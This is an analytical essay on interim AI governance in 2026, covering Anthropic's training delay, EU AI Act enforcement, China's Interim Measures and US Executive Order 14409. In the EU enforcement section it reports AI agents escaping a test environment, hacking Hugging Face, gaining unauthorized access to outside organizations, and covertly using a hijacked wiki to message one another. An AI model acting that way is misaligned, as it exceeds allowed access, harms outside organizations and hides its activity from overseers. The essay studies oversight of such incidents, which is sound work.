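The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists whether a joint slowdown by AI companies would need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, though they would welcome clearer guidance from the agencies. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

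Existing law offers companies some ways to coordinate with less antitrust risk. The Justice Department can tell them in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand reports from developers, also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. Officials used this provision during the COVID-19 pandemic to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. Using it again would need no new statute, but it would need a willing president, and Trump had publicly rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

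### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. By contrast, Fortune reported that OpenAI paused training in September after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment.

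As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making later models more capable. The aim is to slow a loop in which each model helps to build a better one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, including a legally required wait that would start at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access much like that of employees, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also recommended.

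Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

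The number is small because only pretraining stops. During the six weeks, researchers keep looking for better algorithms, and the company keeps improving its existing models through post-training, the later stages in which a model learns particular skills and behavior. A model whose pretraining starts in January can use this progress, so it should be better than one started in November. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain this effect in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which discusses a different plan, from OpenAI's chief scientist, to cap how good pretrained models may become. They call the stored-up progress an overhang. A company that lifts its limit can use the overhang to return close to its old trend. A company that pauses for six weeks mostly loses the help that the new model would have given to research during that time.

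The 14-day wait affects that help directly, and the delays add up because the wait applies to every new model. Its effect is still limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of the wait using the AI Futures Project's model. The table compares the estimates with one from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) for a much stronger measure, a cap on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

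| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, other research continuing | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before every new model joins research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for the first two estimates) | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months; 126 days |
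| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development |

All of these estimates come from one group's modeling, and Lifland says the waiting-period figures are highly uncertain. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that developers keep to it throughout the period when AI speeds up AI research, whereas Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. The AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible and believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so it has some reason to find six weeks unimpressive. Still, the main result does not depend on anyone's views about a pause, because delaying one step while all the others continue gains little time.

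But the stated purpose of the delay was not to buy time for the world. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what security changes the company made between November and January, and it has no obligation to tell them in detail.

One reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was a real delay, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work. The evaluators inside the company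 could settle the question by publishing the training schedule as it stood in October.

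## The EU code of practice and China's Interim Measures

Anthropic delayed voluntarily, whereas the EU and China have used stopgaps backed by binding law. In July 2023 seven Chinese government bodies issued rules for chatbots and other generative AI services. These rules, called the Interim Measures, still apply. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Companies may refuse to sign the code, but the duties it explains come from the AI Act and apply to them anyway.

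### A law that takes seven years to start

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI mostly by its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring but none for companies that make general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that these companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators compromised in December by putting broad binding duties in the Act and leaving the details to a code of practice. National governments gave their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul commitments, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

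Most of the AI Act's duties started later. EUbusiness sets out the stages for general-purpose models, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the dates that a 2026 amendment changed.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as scoring people unfairly for their social behavior |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
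| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; labels for deepfakes and notices on chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses (originally August 2026) |
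| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The last duties will start seven years and three months after the proposal, about as long as the UK took to get from a green paper to binding duties on illegal content.

### Why the code came before the standards

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how secure a model has to be.

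EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonized standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators must assume it complies unless there is evidence otherwise. No such standard existed for general-purpose models, and the standards bodies were already late with the ones for high-risk uses. The Act therefore let companies rely on a code of practice until a standard appeared.

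Independent experts wrote the code over ten months, with comments from nearly a thousand participants on three drafts. It was due on 2 May 2025 and came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties took effect.

Signing the code doesn't bring the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods. A company that doesn't sign must prove compliance in some other way. Enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they adhere to the code, according to the Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected less scrutiny and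 smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, since the Commission must take code commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Unlike the White House commitments, the EU code is tied to legal duties. A company that leaves the code still has every duty in the Act, and loses only the simplest way of showing that it meets them.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

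1. The company writes a framework that sorts risk into tiers, defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the current model has reached.
2. For each model, it examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It tests the model and, in most cases, brings in independent outside evaluators as well.
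4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable under its own tiers. If not, it must reduce the risk before it goes ahead, or else hold back or withdraw the model.
5. It protects the model's weights against outside thieves and against insiders.
6. It sends the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models, a report explaining all this before release.
7. If something goes badly wrong, it files an initial report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

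Much of this resembles the frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul, and each company still sets its own risk thresholds. But an official now receives the framework and the model report and can challenge them. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but gives no one the job of telling it that its thresholds are too high. The insider requirement also goes further than the companies did on their own. Anthropic, for example, had excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard two months earlier.

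### Who signed

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories the Commission announced on 1 August 2025. The Commission's page on the code later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the other signatories are too small for the safety chapter to apply to them.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, having called the copyright rules an overreach, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency duties. Meta refused to sign anything. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer appears on the list, although anyone in Europe can download models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

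That accusation has some merit, because a company that refuses to sign faces the same duties with less guidance and probably more questions. But this pressure is also the most likely reason the code reached companies that purely voluntary accords had missed. xAI never joined the White House commitments but signed the code's safety chapter. As of November 2025, Mistral and IBM had not published a framework under the Seoul commitments, but both signed the code, which requires one for any model with systemic risk.

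### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For the first year the AI Office could only ask for cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain the office's first choice. Formal powers are for cases where the dialogues fall short.

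The rules of procedure came eight days after the powers did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how a company must give access to its model, how the Commission picks outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access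 they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second demand and then fine it.

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. On 9 October the European Commission had convened a special meeting of its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control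 incidents and AI that improves itself.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Four months into enforcement, it had not announced a fine or order against any developer.

The delay is partly legal. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an agent escaping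 into another company's systems. The Commission has a better argument if OpenAI was also selling a closely related model, because the Act's security and risk duties would already apply to that model.

A second OpenAI case exposed a gap in the reporting deadlines. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring of 2026, made about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed an incident report. But the code's deadlines depend on the type of damage, and nobody had shown that the agents harmed anyone or stole anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences. It adds that a regime fails if it depends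 on the company being the first to notice an incident and the company misses it.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, made a similar complaint about Hugging Face. He said the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can credibly threaten to recall a model only if its staff can show that the model is dangerous, which takes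 skilled testers. On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of recalls, but the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and the Commission argued that companies could not prepare for them because the harmonized standards were late, the guidance was unfinished, and many countries had not named the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

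In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties once standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for high-risk uses. The final amendment set fixed dates instead, which helps companies plan, but the duties could still start before the standards are finished.

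Opponents saw the package as a retreat. An open letter from 127 civil society organizations called the wider set of digital reforms the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but worried about postponing protections while AI was spreading so quickly. The delay is also unfair to companies that had spent money preparing for the original date.

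The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The most lasting effect of the 16-month delay is therefore to exempt the systems that companies launch during it, possibly for as long as those systems stay in use. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply eventually, but a private employer's hiring tool may never have to.

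Other laws cover part of the gap. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people, equality law forbids discrimination whatever tool the employer used, and sector rules still apply to products such as medical devices. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But these laws mostly help after the harm is done. A rejected applicant who suspects a hiring tool is biased can sue, but the AI Act would have required the developer to check the tool's data for bias before selling it and to design the tool to keep logs that the applicant's lawyer could request.

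The amendment also tightened the rules by banning AI that makes non-consensual sexual images. The Commission had not proposed this ban, which lawmakers added after the Grok scandal. It took effect on 2 December 2026. This was fast for the EU, though it came almost eleven months after Indonesia blocked Grok. The ban covers every such tool in all 27 member countries and will not lapse when a company gives an assurance. The Commission had already opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

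### China's filing system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release. The final Interim Measures followed on 13 July, eight days before the White House commitments, and took effect on 15 August.

China could move this fast because the Measures are departmental rules rather than a statute. Agencies issued them under existing laws, mainly those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. After a month of public comment, the agencies softened the draft. It would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final text asks them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy. The agencies also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and the draft's own scale of fines.

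The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data, protect users' information, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal content. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public are exempt. The Measures therefore do not cover a dangerous model that stays inside the laboratory, and the EU's Act may not either.

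The main control, Article 17, requires any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators treat most public chatbots as such services. The company applies to its provincial internet regulator, submitting its instructions for data labelers, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and a report on its own security tests. Officials try the model themselves before the file goes to the Cyberspace Administration of China in Beijing. The filing works like a license, because a company cannot lawfully open its service to the public without completing it. Baidu, for example, had been testing its chatbot Ernie Bot with invited users since March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, sixteen days after the Measures took effect.

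A technical document from February 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, gives the pass marks:

- Inspectors sample at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
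- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set that it ought to answer, including questions on China's political system, history and national heroes.

The last requirement stops a company from passing by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The company can run the tests itself or hire someone to do so. This has the usual weakness of self-assessment, but officials also try the model themselves, which gives the company a reason to be honest.

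The CAC publishes lists of the services that have passed, which numbered 302 by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Services that only call a listed model go through a simpler registration with the local regulator, and the CAC counts them separately.

### How officials enforce the Measures

Article 21 of China's Interim Measures applies the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Most known cases involve small operators. In 2024, a district regulator in Chongqing suspended an AI writing site's text generator for 15 days because it had produced prohibited content.

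Most of the enforcement figures come from large campaigns. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. These totals do not separate unfiled chatbots from face-swapping apps, and the CAC did not explain what happened to most of the operators.

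Courts have also used the Measures. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court relied partly on the Measures in finding that the company had been careless, because it offered no way to complain and did not warn users about infringement or label the images. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The ruling shows that a rule written for regulators can also help a private claimant.

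### Why the Measures are still interim

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its list of bills to prepare. The 2024 list included it again, but the 2025 list replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. Chinese scholars have published at least two complete drafts of a general AI law, but the legislature has not passed one.

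The government has not fully explained the change. It probably worries about burdening Chinese companies as they compete with American ones, and it may have little need for a statute. The Measures already give it control over which chatbots the public can use, and agencies can add a standard or a new rule in months without amending a law. Interim rules in China can also last for decades. The country collected value-added tax, its largest tax, under "interim regulations" from January 1994 until a statute replaced them in January 2026.

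Chinese regulators have built on the Measures. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people and hidden marks in its files, and platforms have had to check for those marks and warn users. The EU's equivalent duties began eleven months later, and Yicai reports that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that act as human companions, also titled interim measures. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force from January 2026, put a general article on AI into a statute for the first time, but the detailed duties remain in the agencies' rules.

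China therefore doesn't fit neatly with either prediction about stopgaps. Officials clearly learned from the Measures, because the pass marks and the labeling rule grew out of them. But the Measures also seem to have reduced the pressure for a law, since they work well enough for the people who would have to write one.

### Better compliance, or more paperwork

The best evidence that legal backing changes conduct comes from China's censorship rules. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Some of the gap could come from censored training data that any Chinese developer would have used. But companies have strong commercial reasons to make a chatbot helpful, so they probably wouldn't tolerate so many refusals without the filing rules.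 Outsiders can check this compliance by asking the models the same questions.

China's tests for forbidden content do not protect against every danger. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center has an interest in that result, and it ran the downloadable weights itself, without any filters that DeepSeek may use on its service in China. Still, the finding is consistent with a system that rewards models for passing tests on forbidden content and barely examines how they hold up under a determined attack.

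The European evidence is also mixed. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission could not issue fines for the first year, and Euractiv reported that many developers published only a sketchy summary or none. The voluntary accords achieved about as much, so a legal duty without an enforcer appears to add little. Within weeks of the start of enforcement, the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies. If those companies now publish proper summaries, comparing the two years will give unusually clear evidence of the effect of enforcement.

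On safety, the AI Office has obtained information that no voluntary accord could secure, because companies must answer its questions. Signatories of the election accord could ignore a research institute's letter, and many did. OpenAI filed a report on the wiki, but the spokesperson would not disclose when, and the Act requires such reports "without undue delay." OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code a year before their agents broke into other organizations, and the researchers who criticize the paperwork can fairly point out that neither company's paperwork prevented the break-ins. The Commission can reply that it had no power to enforce the code when the Hugging Face breach happened.

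The office keeps most of what it receives confidential, so outsiders cannot yet judge the quality of the model reports. PPC Land describes three channels for companies and individuals to report suspected breaches, and two of them require complainants to give their names. These channels may eventually reveal more than the model reports do.

Outsiders know even less about China. The CAC names the services it approved but does not publish rejections, test results, or the changes it demanded before approval. A list of 700 approved services could mean that nearly all companies comply or that officials approve nearly everyone who submits the forms. Waiting times would be a useful clue, but the CAC does not publish those either.

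## Executive Order 14409 and pre-release testing

When a new model alarmed US officials in April 2026, the United States had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but no filing system like China's or general AI law like the EU's. Over the next eight weeks, the Trump administration drafted an order on reviewing models before release, dropped it hours before the signing ceremony, and then signed a slightly weaker version as Executive Order 14409.

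### The announcement of Mythos

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

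An attacker with the same model could do this too, so Anthropic kept it from the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws first. Anthropic had also been discussing the model with US officials. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of Wall Street banks in Washington to warn them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

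### The testing agreements

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) dates the government's agreements with the two companies to 29 August 2024. The agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute early access to major new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for informing the public about the testing and did not cover the other frontier companies.

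The administration narrowed the second gap four weeks after the Mythos announcement. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do, whereas a test of the finished product would partly measure how well it refuses requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part.

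### The draft that Trump pulled

Trump was due to sign an executive order adding a formal process on 21 May. The White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing, but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning and passed on the industry's concern that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and help China catch up.

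Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead. The industry was divided, with OpenAI reportedly supporting the order (SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026)). Trump's coalition was also divided, and days earlier his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing compulsory.

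Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, twelve days after the canceled ceremony and 56 days after the Mythos announcement. Politico had published the leaked draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final text nearly identical. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable changes. The final text cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

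Neither change addressed Sacks' objection, because a 30-day review can become licensing as easily as a 90-day one. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war".

The shorter period does make the work more manageable. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could handle the queue under the 90-day draft, and cited a recent stretch in which companies released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models under review at any time if each review took the full 90 days, and about two if each took 30.

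### How the review works

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. The review has four steps, and a developer can decline the last three.

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
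2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get early access in order to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

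The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order requires no wait between then and public release. A developer could therefore give the model to its partners and the public on the same day and still comply with the text.

The review also covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, although CAISI could still test the model under the separate agreements, which cover national security more generally. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's main government contact for this kind of testing. But the order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gave NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consultative role through the Commerce Department.

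Section 2 directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, and the AI companies and infrastructure operators that choose to join. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to patch first. This is a sensible response to Mythos, because a model that finds thousands of flaws can overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

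The choice of the Treasury puzzled people in the industry, because CISA and NIST normally do this work. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the choice reflects Bessent's influence over AI policy after Mythos. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for a clearinghouse.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to take two Anthropic models offline.

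### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The administration met its deadline of 1 August, 116 days after the Mythos announcement. The White House would discuss the framework with companies on 4 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

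Some companies got a preview of the review framework, but developers of open-source models were largely left out, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 3 September 2026).

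The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

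There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. It does not require secrecy for the framework, which covers matters such as how a company applies and who can become a trusted partner. The table shows how little outsiders can learn.

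| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which models count as covered frontier models? | Those above a threshold of cyber capability, which is secret |
| Who can be a trusted partner? | Whoever the developer and the government choose; they have published no criteria |
| What happens if testers find a serious danger? | The order does not specify |
| Which companies take part? | The White House would not say in August who had seen the framework |
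| Can developers also let allied governments test a model? | Unclear |

An industry source raised the question about allies with Axios in May. On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed it among the questions that nobody outside the process could answer. The question matters to any ally that wants to run its own safety tests before a release.

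In November the dispute spread to the testing center, which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is an independent division of the Commerce Department. This arrangement could let a president's staff learn about a company's unreleased model, and perhaps influence the findings, without involving any of the officials named in the order.

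### The twelve-day delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of a release that changed at the government's request. OpenAI previewed the model on 26 June 2026 for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. In its announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI said officials had asked for the limited preview after seeing the company's plans and the model's capabilities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company a green light for one.

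The evidence for what caused the limited release is unusually good, because the company said what it would otherwise have done. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also attributes the limited release to pressure from the administration.

However, the delay shows little about how the framework operates, because agencies didn't finish the framework until five weeks later. The delay also didn't follow the order's design. Under the order, the government gets a model before the trusted partners do, whereas here officials wanted OpenAI to stop at the partner stage until they were satisfied. The order gives officials no say over when that stage ends, but they didn't need it because OpenAI agreed.

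### Is it licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the review is "voluntary" in name only. The center is a liberal think tank and a regular critic of Trump. In Conner's account, the president now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who sees it early and controls when the public gets it, all without a statute. He argues that other companies agree because the export controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to them.

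Similar criticism came from the right. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, concluded that the supposedly voluntary program was compulsory.

Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that would allow licensing, so courts would quickly block an attempt to impose it. This is true of a formal license, but a court can act only if someone sues. OpenAI sells AI services to the Defense Department, which gives it strong reasons to accept a twelve-day wait rather than take its customer to court. The order gives outsiders no enforceable rights.

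The public record supports Conner on GPT-5.6, where a company held back a product until the government approved. It doesn't yet show that a system exists, because the company may have delayed out of nervousness in the weeks after the action against Anthropic. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many models the government has reviewed since August, how many releases it asked companies to change, and whether any company faced consequences for refusing. The administration could publish this information without revealing any of the tests.

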